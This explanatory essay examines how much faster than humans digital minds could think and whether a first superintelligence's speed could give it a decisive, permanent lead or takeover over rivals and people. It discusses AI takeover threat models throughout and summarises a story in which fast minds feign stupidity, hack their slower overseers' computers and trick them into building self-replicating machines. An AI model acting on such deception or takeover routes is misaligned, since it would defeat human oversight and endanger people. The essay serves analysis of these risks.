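# The speed advantage of digital minds, and whether a second superintelligence could catch up with the first

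## What is claimed about fast AI and the first system's lead?

A digital mind is a thinking system that runs on computer hardware. It may be a trained AI, such as a large language model, or an emulation, which is a detailed computer simulation of a particular human brain. Nobody has yet made an emulation. Many writers on AI expect digital minds to think much faster than people do, perhaps thousands of times faster, because electronic components switch far faster than nerve cells fire.

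According to one argument about catastrophic risk, if the first very capable AI thinks fast enough, it could turn a head start of only a few months or days into a permanent lead over later systems. Whoever or whatever holds that lead could then decide what happens to everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), though parts of it are fifty years older.

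### The basic terms

The speed factor is how many times faster than a human a digital mind does the same thinking. Subjective time is calendar time multiplied by the speed factor, so at 100x a digital mind does 100 subjective days of thinking, a little over three months, in one calendar day. Calling this time "subjective" does not imply that the system has experiences.

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. A chess program that beats every living player does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human mind can do, only much faster; to it, a dropped teacup might seem to take hours to reach the floor. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence is at least as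 fast as a person and vastly smarter. *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's reading guide to that chapter, compares the three forms to a baker who improves by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

Speed is the easiest of these advantages to measure, which may be why it gets so much attention, but it need not be the most important. In a short essay also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) named faster processing as the most obvious advantage of machines, but thought better architectures and learning algorithms might matter more.

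Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers call it fast or slow according to how much calendar time it takes, but they disagree on the thresholds. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Govind Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, calls a takeoff of months to years slow. An eighteen-month takeoff would therefore be moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by Pimpale's, so it is safer to go by the stated duration.

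An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. For example, a system might take two months to find a better way of training its successor, the successor one month to find the next improvement, and the one after that two weeks. A takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence could also happen more gradually, through steady work by human researchers.

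The leader is the project or system that is ahead, and the follower is the next one behind it. The leader's clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the point where the leader is now, and its capability lead is how much more it can do than the follower at the same moment. A follower six months behind may have nearly the same product if the field is progressing slowly, but if abilities double every month, the leader is 64 times as capable.

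A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world if it chose to. How large the lead must be depends on the competition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not today. The entry also notes that domination can require much more than the power to destroy, since the dominant party may also have to be safe from attack.

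A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) requires that this agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but a democratic world republic could also be one, as could a superintelligent machine that left people mostly alone and enforced a few background rules. The term therefore doesn't imply that the outcome is good or bad. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. An agent with a decisive strategic advantage might also never form a singleton, because it may choose not to use that advantage.

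### The argument, step by step

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Digital minds can think far faster than people. This is a claim about hardware and software, and it raises the question of how much faster than a human a digital mind could think in practice.
2. A short calendar lead therefore holds a great deal of thinking. Given step 1 this is multiplication. The slow-motion thought experiments, in which the outside world almost stands still for a fast mind, make it vivid, and one has to ask what they show beyond that.
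3. The leader puts the thinking into further improvement, first of its own abilities and then of other technology. The test is what cannot be sped up by thinking faster: an experiment that needs a month, say, or a chip factory that needs years.
4. The gap becomes too large for a follower to close. That depends on whether a head start grows or shrinks when progress accelerates, and on how a later system could close the gap. The record of past technology races, and of AI so far, gives some evidence about how long leads last.
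5. The leader can then stop its rivals. Even a very large capability lead does not guarantee this, so it remains to ask whether the leader could make its lead permanent.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the doubts compound. Someone who gives every step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 33 per cent chance. The conclusion could still be true if the argument fails. For example, a leader might pull away because it has far more compute (the computing hardware and running time available to a project), even if thinking speed matters little.

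Humans would have little reason for comfort even if step 4 of the argument failed. If steps 1 to 3 still held, the result would be several superintelligences, all thinking far faster than people, with none dominating the others.

### Speed over people and speed over a rival

Step 1 compares AI with humans, whereas steps 4 and 5 compare one AI project with another. The two comparisons are easy to confuse, but a speed advantage over humans is not by itself an advantage over a rival AI, because the rival is digital too. If both systems run at 100 times human speed, neither thinks faster than the other.

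Speed matters between AIs because a faster first system can do more thinking before the second arrives. Suppose laboratory A's system reaches superintelligence on 1 January, laboratory B's system reaches the same level on 1 July, and each thinks 100 times as fast as a human. In the intervening six months, A's system does 50 subjective years of thinking, while B's human researchers get half a year. A's system has the full 100x speed advantage during those months because it is competing with humans.

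From 1 July, both systems gain 100 subjective years per calendar year. A keeps whatever it built up during its head start, but its speed advantage over humans no longer extends its lead over B. To keep pulling away, A would need better algorithms that it found between January and July, more compute, or direct action against B.

The example overstates A's advantage, because B's researchers probably won't be working unaided in the spring. B's own system, only months from the threshold, will be doing some of the research at digital speed. The better that system already is, the less accurately the comparison of 50 years with half a year describes the race. Katja Grace (2014) made a related point in *Superintelligence 7*, another instalment of her reading group on Bostrom's book. Before an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which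 suggests to her that the rest of the world is improving at a similar pace.

The conversion itself is simple:

subjective time in the lead = clock-time lead × speed factor

Six months at 100x is 0.5 × 100, or 50 subjective years. One week at 10,000x is 10,000 weeks, or about 192 years.

| Clock-time lead | At 10x | At 100x | At 10,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 10 days | 100 days | 27 years |
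| One week | 10 weeks | 1.9 years | 192 years |
| One month | 10 months | 8.3 years | 833 years |
| Six months | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |

The first system's head start in thinking time is its lead multiplied by the speed factor, so at very high speeds even a tiny lead becomes large. At 10,000x, a lead of less than two days is worth 50 years of thought, the same as a six-month lead at 100x. At 10x, a one-week lead is worth ten weeks of thought, which few people would call insurmountable. How worrying the argument is therefore depends heavily on the speed factor.

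These are years of consecutive thought by one mind, and the time of many workers is not a perfect substitute. A hundred people working for six months also put in 50 person-years, but none of them has more than six months to follow an idea through. In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner. An AI project can run its system fast and also run many copies, but the copies add to the total amount of thinking without lengthening any single line of thought.

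The table also assumes a constant speed factor, and it measures thinking time rather than results. Fifty subjective years might not produce what human science achieved between 1950 and 2000, because scientists then also had fifty calendar years of experiments to learn from.

### Where the argument comes from

The expectation that machines would soon leave people behind is about as old as the electronic computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes Alan Turing as saying in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". It also notes that the statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1959, some years before he gave it that name.

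The term "intelligence explosion" comes from Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations sometimes omit this condition. For example, organism.earth's collection of his sayings, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, ends the sentence before it.

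In the same collection, Good also expected computers to reach a pulse-speed advantage of "say a million over the brain". Yet he thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would need to be "ultraparallel", carrying out a very large number of operations at once. In his reasoning, skill at designing machines drives the explosion, and raw speed helps. His famous passage compares the machine with man and does not mention a second machine. Good is thus a source for step 3, and to some extent for step 1, but that passage does not support step 4 or 5.

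The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted the passage, including its proviso, in his essay *Technological Singularity*. Pimpale credits Vinge with popularizing Good's ideas in the 1990s and with influencing both Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety. Bostrom's work introduces the rival. In his 2005 note on singletons, Bostrom wrote that an agency with a decisive lead from a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use its superiority to prevent others from catching up. This is step 5, though he had not yet explained much about how the lead would arise.

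In chapter 3 of his 2014 book, Bostrom claims that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times human speed could do a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. In chapter 5 he asks whether one project could get far enough ahead to dominate, and says this depends on how long the takeoff lasts. In a fast takeoff, the first project would almost certainly finish before any other began. In a slow one, several projects would go through it side by side, and in a moderate one either could happen. Thinking speed matters here mainly because machines that improve themselves at digital speed could make the takeoff short. If the takeoff is long for other reasons, the worry about one project dominating is much weaker, even if the speed claim is entirely right. Pimpale takes roughly this position about current kinds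 of systems, arguing that large language models need long training runs, so a takeoff built on them would last months to years and a single dominant leader would be less likely.

The main opposing view is that technology spreads from leaders to everyone else through publication, sale, copying, staff moves or theft, and that the rest of the world together outpaces any one project. In a comment on Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would account for only a modest fraction of world output even if its productivity rose 10,000-fold. He agreed, however, that a very fast change in capability, especially an unexpected one, could bring a decisive advantage.

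## How much faster than a human could a digital mind think?

Estimates usually start by comparing components. A neuron, the brain's signalling cell, fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about 2 GHz, or two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times as fast. Signals in the brain travel along axons, the long fibres of nerve cells, at up to about 120 metres a second. Light in an optical link travels at about 200 million metres a second through glass and 300 million through empty space, roughly two million times as fast. Bostrom's 2014 book makes both comparisons, and *Superintelligence 5* lists them among the hardware advantages of digital minds.

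Neither number is a speed factor, because a clock cycle is not a thought.

### Why ten million is not a thinking speed

A person needs about half a second to recognise an object. At 200 firings a second, a chain of neurons firing one after another can complete at most 100 steps in that time. The brain needs so few steps because it does an enormous amount of work in each one. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that the brain has about 100 billion neurons and about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them.

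A processor core is ten million times faster than a neuron, but a rough calculation suggests that a mind simulated on a single core would run 150,000 times slower than a person, because the core would have to do the brain's parallel work one step at a time. Suppose that each neuron fires three times a second on average, in line with the "few spikes per second" that Zheng and Meister give for the cortex, and that the simulation has to process every firing at every synapse. That makes 300 trillion events a second. A core that handled one event per cycle would get through two billion a second, so it would need about 42 hours to simulate one second of brain activity.

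Matching human speed would then take 150,000 such cores working in perfect coordination, and running 10,000 times as fast would take 1.5 billion. The real number could be much higher, because one event per cycle is an optimistic assumption. It could also be lower if an emulation can leave out most of the detail, but nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs.

The ratio also depends on which firing rate is used. The same processor is almost 700 million times faster when compared with the average of three firings a second instead of the peak of 200.

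Language models also work in serial steps. A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the computer has to work through all the model's layers in order and fetch the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, from memory. Fetching them is often the slowest part. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, uses 49 billion weights per token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*. If each weight takes up one byte and a chip can read 5 terabytes a second, the chip cannot produce more than about 100 tokens a second, however fast it does arithmetic. Dividing the model among several chips raises that limit but adds time for passing results between them.

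Energy and heat also limit speed. Heat is the main reason processor clocks have stayed at a few gigahertz for about two decades. Engineers can add more chips instead, but those need power and cooling too, and spreading them out lengthens the connections.

### Measured speeds of language models

On ordinary hardware, most 2026 figures for leading models are between 40 and 80 output tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras faster tokens please* gives about 40 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and 70 to just over 100 for its more expensive "fast" mode. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measured 54 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, and gives another reading of 45 in *GPT-6 Astra*. The August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro runs at 78.

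Specialised hardware is much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed, on Cerebras chips that are each the size of a whole silicon wafer. In its account of the service, Cerebras attributes the speed largely to memory. Each wafer holds 44 gigabytes beside its 900,000 cores, which can together read 21,000 terabytes a second. But the model is too large for one wafer, so every token has to pass through several in turn. In May, VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reported 981 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6, a model whose weights anyone can download.

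For the human side, Zheng and Meister give 120 words a minute for an advanced typist and 160 for comfortable narration. Their figures for reading work out at roughly 340 to 540 words a minute. A common rule of thumb counts an English token as three-quarters of a word. The conversion for Ultrafast is then:

750 tokens per second × 0.75 × 60 = 33,750 words per minute

33,750 ÷ 160 ≈ 211 times the speed of speech

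| System | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Times speaking speed | Times typing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 40 | 1,800 | 11 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | 45–54 | 2,000–2,400 | 13–15 | 17–20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 3,500 | 22 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 33,750 | 211 | 281 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 44,000 | 276 | 368 |

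A 2 GHz processor runs 37 million cycles in the time a model generating 54 tokens per second takes to produce one token. Most of the components' ten-million-fold speed advantage is used up by the computation needed to produce each token.

The table compares rates of producing words, which may be very different from rates of thinking. Models vary widely in how many tokens they need. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. If both ran at 54 tokens per second, Astra would spend about eight minutes generating text for each task and Fable would spend 24. Even a single model can take very different times at nearly the same token rate. In the later Artificial Analysis reading, Astra ran at 45 and 47 tokens per second at its two highest effort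 settings, but it took 19.2 minutes per task at one and 9.4 at the other, and the scores differed by two points.

Failed attempts lower the effective speed as well. If a model gets a problem right only on the third try, it has taken roughly three times as long as the successful attempt alone. But the human rates overstate how fast people think. The typist is copying a manuscript, and hardly anyone has new ideas at 160 words a minute for a whole day. The conversion could therefore be wrong in either direction.

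A better measure would be to time a person and a model on the same task, done to the same standard. If a programmer needs four hours and the model needs eight minutes, the speed factor for that task is 30. On other tasks it may be 2 or 300, and a task the model cannot do has no speed factor.

A model that produced words at 10,000 times the speed of speech would need to generate about 36,000 tokens per second, about 36 times the highest rate in the table. Bostrom's 10,000x emulation is an illustration, and the passage describing it, which Milan reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, includes no calculation showing that hardware could support such a speed.

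The gap between standard and Ultrafast processing means that equally capable digital minds can run at quite different speeds, so a rival might run faster than the leader.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister measured human speed in a different unit. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, so their typist produces:

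2 words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

They found similar rates in tasks with little or no typing. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded study it first, and one record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits in that time, or about 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5 bits per second. Their list also includes higher rates, with 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech across 17 languages, so the headline figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

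As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. It counts which key a typist presses, but not how hard. The rate therefore leaves out most of what goes on in the brain. A chess player who thinks hard for ten minutes and then picks one of 30 legal moves has produced about 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second. So the rate does not show that a computer could reproduce human thought by processing 10 bits per second.

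The estimate also doesn't provide independent evidence for a large speed factor. By the formula used for the typist, a model at 54 tokens per second produces about 200 bits per second, or 20 times as much as the typist. This is the same factor as in the table, expressed in different units. At 750 tokens per second, the result is about 2,800 bits per second. Zheng and Meister expect machines "with cognition at kilobits/s" to take over roads from human drivers, but they infer this from the growth of computing power and have not measured it.

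*On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* notes that the estimate is contentious. One objection is that people absorb a lot unconsciously. Zheng and Meister reply that when kittens grew up among vertical stripes, their brains adapted to a change in their surroundings worth only about two bits. They concede that people could in principle take in more information unconsciously, but they know of no convincing proposal for how this would happen.

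Zheng and Meister's work gives another reason to think that the speed of a brain's parts is a very poor guide to the speed of the whole. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can take in over a billion bits per second, while a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about ten, as many as the entire person's behaviour expresses. They also describe central thinking as strictly serial, so that even grandmasters consider chess moves one at a time. They suggest that this may go back to early animals, whose brains had only one body to steer. An emulation would presumably inherit the restriction, but another kind of digital mind might not.

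### A year's work in 11 days

Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, shows how much of the gain on a large job can come from running many copies of a model at once. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May. The new version passed Bun's entire test suite before he adopted it. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025, so he is not a neutral reporter. But Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found that it was running the Rust version.

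Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. If so, the project, which took 11 days, went about 33 times faster in calendar time. He ran about 50 automated workflows in those 11 days, up to four at once, each with 16 instances of Claude, so as many as 64 instances worked in parallel.

A year of work by three engineers is 1,095 person-days. If that work had divided perfectly, 64 engineers would have finished it in 17 days, and the 64 instances of Claude took 11. On that assumption, the 33-fold gain comes from having about 21 times as many workers, each getting about 1.6 times as much done per day. The 1.6 includes the advantage of working through nights and weekends.

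The token counts are consistent with this. The instances produced 690 million output tokens, which is about 726 per second in total, or 11 per second for each instance if all 64 ran throughout. That is about four times the speed of a fast typist and well below the normal speed of such models. Fewer instances may have been running for much of the time, and those that were running often had waits that faster thinking would not have shortened. Some tests took over a minute, and a slow search occasionally froze the disk for several minutes.

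Raw speed was clearest at the start. On 4 May alone, the instances added almost 800,000 lines of code, none of which worked yet. They spent most of the remaining time on about 16,000 compiler errors and then on failing tests.

Early on, instances working in parallel in the same folder ran commands that interfered with one another's work, so Sumner banned those commands and split the job among four separate copies of the code. He also had two instances review each piece of code that another instance wrote. The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. It would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

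The task suited this approach unusually well because Sumner could divide the translation file by file, and the instances could find their errors by running a test suite with over a million checks. The comparison with people also relies on his own estimate of how long they would have taken. A real team of 64 engineers would probably have needed much longer than 17 days, because few of them would have known the code and they would have had to coordinate. Being able to start dozens of workers within minutes, all using the same written instructions, is an important advantage of digital minds, but it is separate from thinking fast.

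### One fast mind or many slower ones

An AI project can use its compute to run one mind faster or to run more copies of it. The economist Robin Hanson discusses this choice for emulations in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). In the simplest case, hardware that runs 100 minds at human speed could instead run one mind at 100 times human speed. Both yield 100 years of thinking per calendar year.

If the exchange really were even, speed would usually be the better choice, because adding copies does not lengthen any single line of thought, and copies also have to spend time communicating. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and a person needs an hour per step. One mind at 100 times human speed finishes in ten hours, while 100 copies at human speed may still need close to 1,000. Grace suggests in *Superintelligence 5* that a fast mind can do anything a comparable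 group can do, at least as well. She considers one counterexample, that a group may combine different knowledge and approaches, but notes that a single fast mind could also try different approaches at different times.

With current language models, the tradeoff between the number of conversations and the speed of each is far from one-to-one. Once a chip has fetched a model's weights from memory, it can use them for many conversations in the same pass. Serving more conversations at once therefore raises the chip's total output but slows each conversation. SemiAnalysis calls this tradeoff the throughput-interactivity frontier.

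Prices reflect the trade-off between speed and total output. According to the investment firm Activant Capital, the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 costs six times as much as the standard mode. It was initially 2.5 times as fast, but that has since fallen to about 1.75 times. For the price of one fast instance producing 70 to 100 tokens per second, a customer can run six standard instances that together produce 240 tokens per second. The price difference probably overstates the difference in hardware cost, because SemiAnalysis believes the fast mode is Anthropic's most profitable product.

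Some forecasts therefore have the number of AI systems growing much more than their speed. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives the example of an AI company with 30,000 systems, each as good as a top human expert and thinking at 30 times human speed. The paper then supposes that effective compute, which combines hardware and software efficiency, grows a million-fold. Using an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, it arrives at 30 million systems thinking at 120 times human speed. The number of systems grows 1,000-fold and their speed only fourfold, for a combined factor of 4,000. Much of the rest of the increase in compute goes into making each system more capable.

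| | Systems | Speed factor | Human-years of thought per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30,000 | 30x | 900,000 |
| After | 30 million | 120x | 3.6 billion |

The starting values are assumptions, and Forethought has little confidence in its exact numbers. The billions of human-years in the last column are the total across many parallel lines of thought. A six-month lead at 120x gives each line only 60 subjective years.

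Those parallel lines of work produce less in total than their number suggests. To account for researchers getting in one another's way, Forethought's model raises research effort to a power, λ. If λ is 0.5, 100 times as many researchers would do only ten times as much work. It is uncertain how strong this effect would be among copies of one AI. They might coordinate better than people do, or they might all make the same mistakes.

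### Why signals seem slower to a faster mind

Speeding up a mind does not speed up the signals that reach it, so each delay lasts longer in subjective time. A signal through optical fibre needs about 0.1 second to reach the far side of the Earth. For a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, that is 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 subjective seconds, or about 17 minutes, and a reply takes another 17.

| Distance through fibre | Actual delay, one way | At 100x | At 10,000x | At 1,000,000x |
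|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m, within a data centre | 1 microsecond | 0.1 millisecond | 10 milliseconds | 1 second |
| 20 km, across a city | 0.1 millisecond | 10 milliseconds | 1 second | 1.7 minutes |
| 20,000 km, to the far side of the Earth | 0.1 second | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

Real networks add further delays. Two minds running at 10,000 times human speed could hold an ordinary conversation within one building, but between continents their exchanges would be more like letters. Very fast minds that work together therefore have a reason to stay physically close, and a project that spreads its copies around the world loses some of the benefit of speed.

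The same problem arises inside a single mind. A signal at 120 metres a second crosses 15 centimetres of brain in a little over a thousandth of a second. To keep the same timing at 10,000x, an emulation would have to get the signal across its hardware in a ten-thousandth of that time, during which light in fibre travels only about 25 metres. At a million times human speed, the limit would be 25 centimetres. Many nerve fibres are slower, which would allow the hardware to be larger. Still, an emulation at 10,000x would need roughly 1.5 billion cores, equivalent to almost 1,700 Cerebras wafers, and it would be difficult to fit those into a space 25 metres across with their power supply and cooling.

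## What do the slow-motion thought experiments show?

An intuition pump is a short story that makes a conclusion feel obvious. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term in 1980 to criticise John Searle's Chinese room. In Searle's story, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle wants the reader to conclude that running a program is never enough for understanding. In *Chapter 10 "INTUITION PUMPS"* (Brockman, 1996), Dennett says of such stories that "they're not arguments", but he likes them. His examples include Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon.

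Dennett tests an intuition pump by following the advice of his co-author Douglas Hofstadter to "turn all the knobs". He changes one detail at a time and sees whether the intuition survives. If a minor change to a detail destroys the intuition, that detail was probably producing it. When he and Hofstadter applied this to the Chinese room, one of the details they changed was how fast the man in the room works. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* collects Dennett's main passages on knob-turning. Dennett also has a rule of thumb that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality.

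Three intuition pumps about speed come up often in discussions of AI, and their speed factors run from 10,000 to about 60 billion.

### The falling teacup

Bostrom imagines a mind running at 10,000 times human speed whose friend drops a teacup. In the passage, which Milan reproduces, the cup sinks towards the carpet "over the course of several hours", during which the mind can order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

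The fall would actually be shorter than that. For a drop of one metre:

time to fall = √(2 × 1 m ÷ 9.81 m/s²) ≈ 0.45 seconds

0.45 seconds × 10,000 = 4,500 seconds, or 75 minutes

For the fall to last three subjective hours, the cup would have to drop almost six metres, or the mind would have to run at about 24,000x. The error does little to weaken Bostrom's point, and his other figures are about right. He says the same mind could read a book in a few seconds, and three seconds at 10,000x is a little over eight subjective hours. He also says a mind running a million times faster than a human could do a millennium of work in one working day, and at that speed a millennium takes 8.8 hours.

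In the 75 subjective minutes the cup takes to fall, the mind could read two short papers and take a nap. But if the shop's website takes one second to respond, the mind waits 2.8 subjective hours, so the cup breaks before the order for a replacement goes through, and next-day delivery then takes 27 subjective years.

The mind in the passage only watches the cup. If it tried to catch the cup with an ordinary human arm, thinking 10,000 times faster would give it less than twice as much time to move the arm as a person has. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, which leaves about 0.25 seconds to get a hand under the cup. The fast mind would react almost immediately, so it would have about 0.45 seconds.

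### The people on the platform

The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses a real film. In about twelve years of explaining the risk from AI, he found that people often asked for a single story of how things would go wrong, thought of a way to prevent it, and went back to thinking there was no risk. He now starts with a general point, that humans are extremely slow. He argues that because transistors switch about 10 million times faster than brain cells fire, digital minds might eventually run 10 million times faster than people.

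Critch then has the listener watch a slow-motion film of people on a railway platform, who hardly move. Next, he asks the listener to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world decide and act 10 million times faster than people. For the AI systems, the year lasts 10 million years, and the humans around them seem as still as plants. An AI could take these humans apart for their carbon, and Critch notes that human civilisation shows little regard for plants or insects.

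Critch said he had tried the argument on about 30 people and had shown the film to about half of them. Everyone seemed more thoughtful after hearing the comparison with plants. Those who also saw the film seemed to spend much more time coming up with their own ideas of what could go wrong.

This is weak evidence. Critch did not describe how he chose who would see the film, so the two groups may have already differed, and the result is his own impression of the conversations. The people who saw the film also got a pause of about half a minute, which might have prompted them to think regardless of what was on the screen. Critch was judging how well the film engages people. One reader asked whether it also gives them a more accurate view of the risk, since someone who has just watched frozen commuters may forget how much of the world an AI could not speed up.

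Readers also disputed how much the film is slowed down. It comes from *Stainless*, a series by the photographer Adam Magyar, who filmed subway platforms from inside arriving trains with a high-speed camera. Critch described the slowdown as around 100x. One reader calculated 26x, because Magyar filmed at 1,300 frames a second and the online video plays at 50. The same reader added that the clip lasts 120 seconds, so at 100x the train would have stopped in 1.2 seconds, which seemed too fast to them.

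The clip's length proves little, because it does not show the whole stop. According to Nautilus' *A Photographer Who Tinkers With Time* (2014), the two-minute clip from New York's Grand Central, apparently the one Critch uses, is an excerpt from a video of almost 11 minutes that covers about a dozen seconds of real time. That is a slowdown of about 55x. PRI (2015) and Nautilus both give 54x, which is 1,300 divided by the 24 frames a second of ordinary cinema. The numbers fit together:

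12 seconds × 1,300 frames a second = 15,600 frames

15,600 frames ÷ 24 frames a second = 650 seconds, or 10.8 minutes

At 50 frames a second, the full video would last only 5.2 minutes. The reader's 26x could still be right for the online excerpt if it plays 50 different frames every second. Other accounts of the series also give figures well below 100x. *The aesthetics of sloooooow motion photography*, drawing on a profile by Joshua Hammer, gives 56x. The Museum of Fine Arts, Houston, in its catalogue entry *Stainless*, gives 1,000 frames a second for the Berlin film and says it stretches twelve seconds to over eight minutes, or about 40x.

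Critch's error, if anything, understates his case, because people already look almost motionless when slowed 54 times or less. But a slowdown of 10 million times is about 185,000 times greater than that of 54. Twelve seconds on the platform would last 3.8 years, and viewers have to take the effect of this larger slowdown on trust.

### Humanity as the fast side

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), humans are the fast minds. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star about every second. Over seven weeks they transmit some four million bits, which form a single picture, and the next picture comes ten years later. Physicists work out so much of the physics behind the pictures that the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

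Millennia later, people understand that they are watching a video. Tentacled aliens, who are not very bright, seem to be running our universe on a computer and are trying to teach its inhabitants the word "rock". The humans pretend to be stupid too. They persuade the aliens to give them internet access, break into alien computers, and trick one alien into mixing some vials that arrive in the mail. The contents assemble themselves into tiny machines that build better machines, and the aliens never suspect anything. Three days have passed for the aliens since they began speaking to the humans, and half a billion years for the humans:

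500 million years ÷ 3 days ≈ 61 billion

This speed factor is about 6,000 times Critch's and six million times Bostrom's, so by Dennett's rule of thumb it deserves suspicion. Even with this advantage, the humans spend a lot of time waiting. Learning the aliens' psychology and getting online takes 30 alien minutes, and working out the network protocols takes another five. Solving the alien version of protein folding takes about a century of human time, or a twentieth of an alien second. Most of the three days must therefore go on laboratory work, the mail and the mixing of the vials. Almost all of humanity spends the wait in frozen storage while a crew of nine runs the Earth. The humans can "begin to do things at a reasonable speed", in the narrator's words, only after the tiny machines exist.

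Speed is also only one of the humans' advantages. The narrator says that the humans "were smarter than them, and thought faster", and they form a whole civilisation. Since Yudkowsky gave them all these advantages at once, the outcome can't show what speed alone would do. The moral he states is about evidence. He argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently, and that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame.

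One critic objected that the humans in the story have an entire universe to compute and experiment in, whereas an AI would have only the hardware and data that people give it. This difference is serious because half a billion years with laboratories could produce far more than the same time spent thinking in a data centre, at least until the AI acquired more equipment.

### Turning the speed down

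Several readers told Critch that 10 million times human speed was implausible. One pointed to the heat that a whole brain's worth of computation would produce at that rate. Another expected future AI hardware to become more like the brain and lose much of its clock-speed advantage. Today's fastest language models produce words only a few hundred times as fast as people speak.

The usual reply to doubts about the larger figure is that a 100x speedup would be enough, and one of the readers who doubted that figure said so himself. A 100x speedup is enough for some of the conclusions but not for others.

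| What the fast mind experiences | At 54x | At 100x | At 10,000x | At 10,000,000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teacup falls one metre | 24 seconds | 45 seconds | 75 minutes | 52 days |
| A person replies to an email after an hour | 2 days | 4 days | 14 months | 1,100 years |
| A person walks at 1.4 metres a second | 2.6 cm a second | 1.4 cm a second | 50 cm an hour | 1.2 cm a day |

To a mind running 10 million times faster than a human, a person walks about as fast as a vigorous plant grows, so Critch's comparison of humans to plants is fair. At 100 times human speed the comparison no longer fits, because a person is more like someone abroad who takes four days to answer a letter, and people can argue, trade and make war at that pace.

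Humans would still be badly outmatched in planning even if they could meet in secret. One reader had argued that speed is useless to an AI that does not know what people are plotting, and that people could meet somewhere without electronics. Another asked him to imagine a war, or a competition between two firms, in which one side has a very secure meeting room but gets only four days a year, about what it would have if its opponent were 100 times faster.

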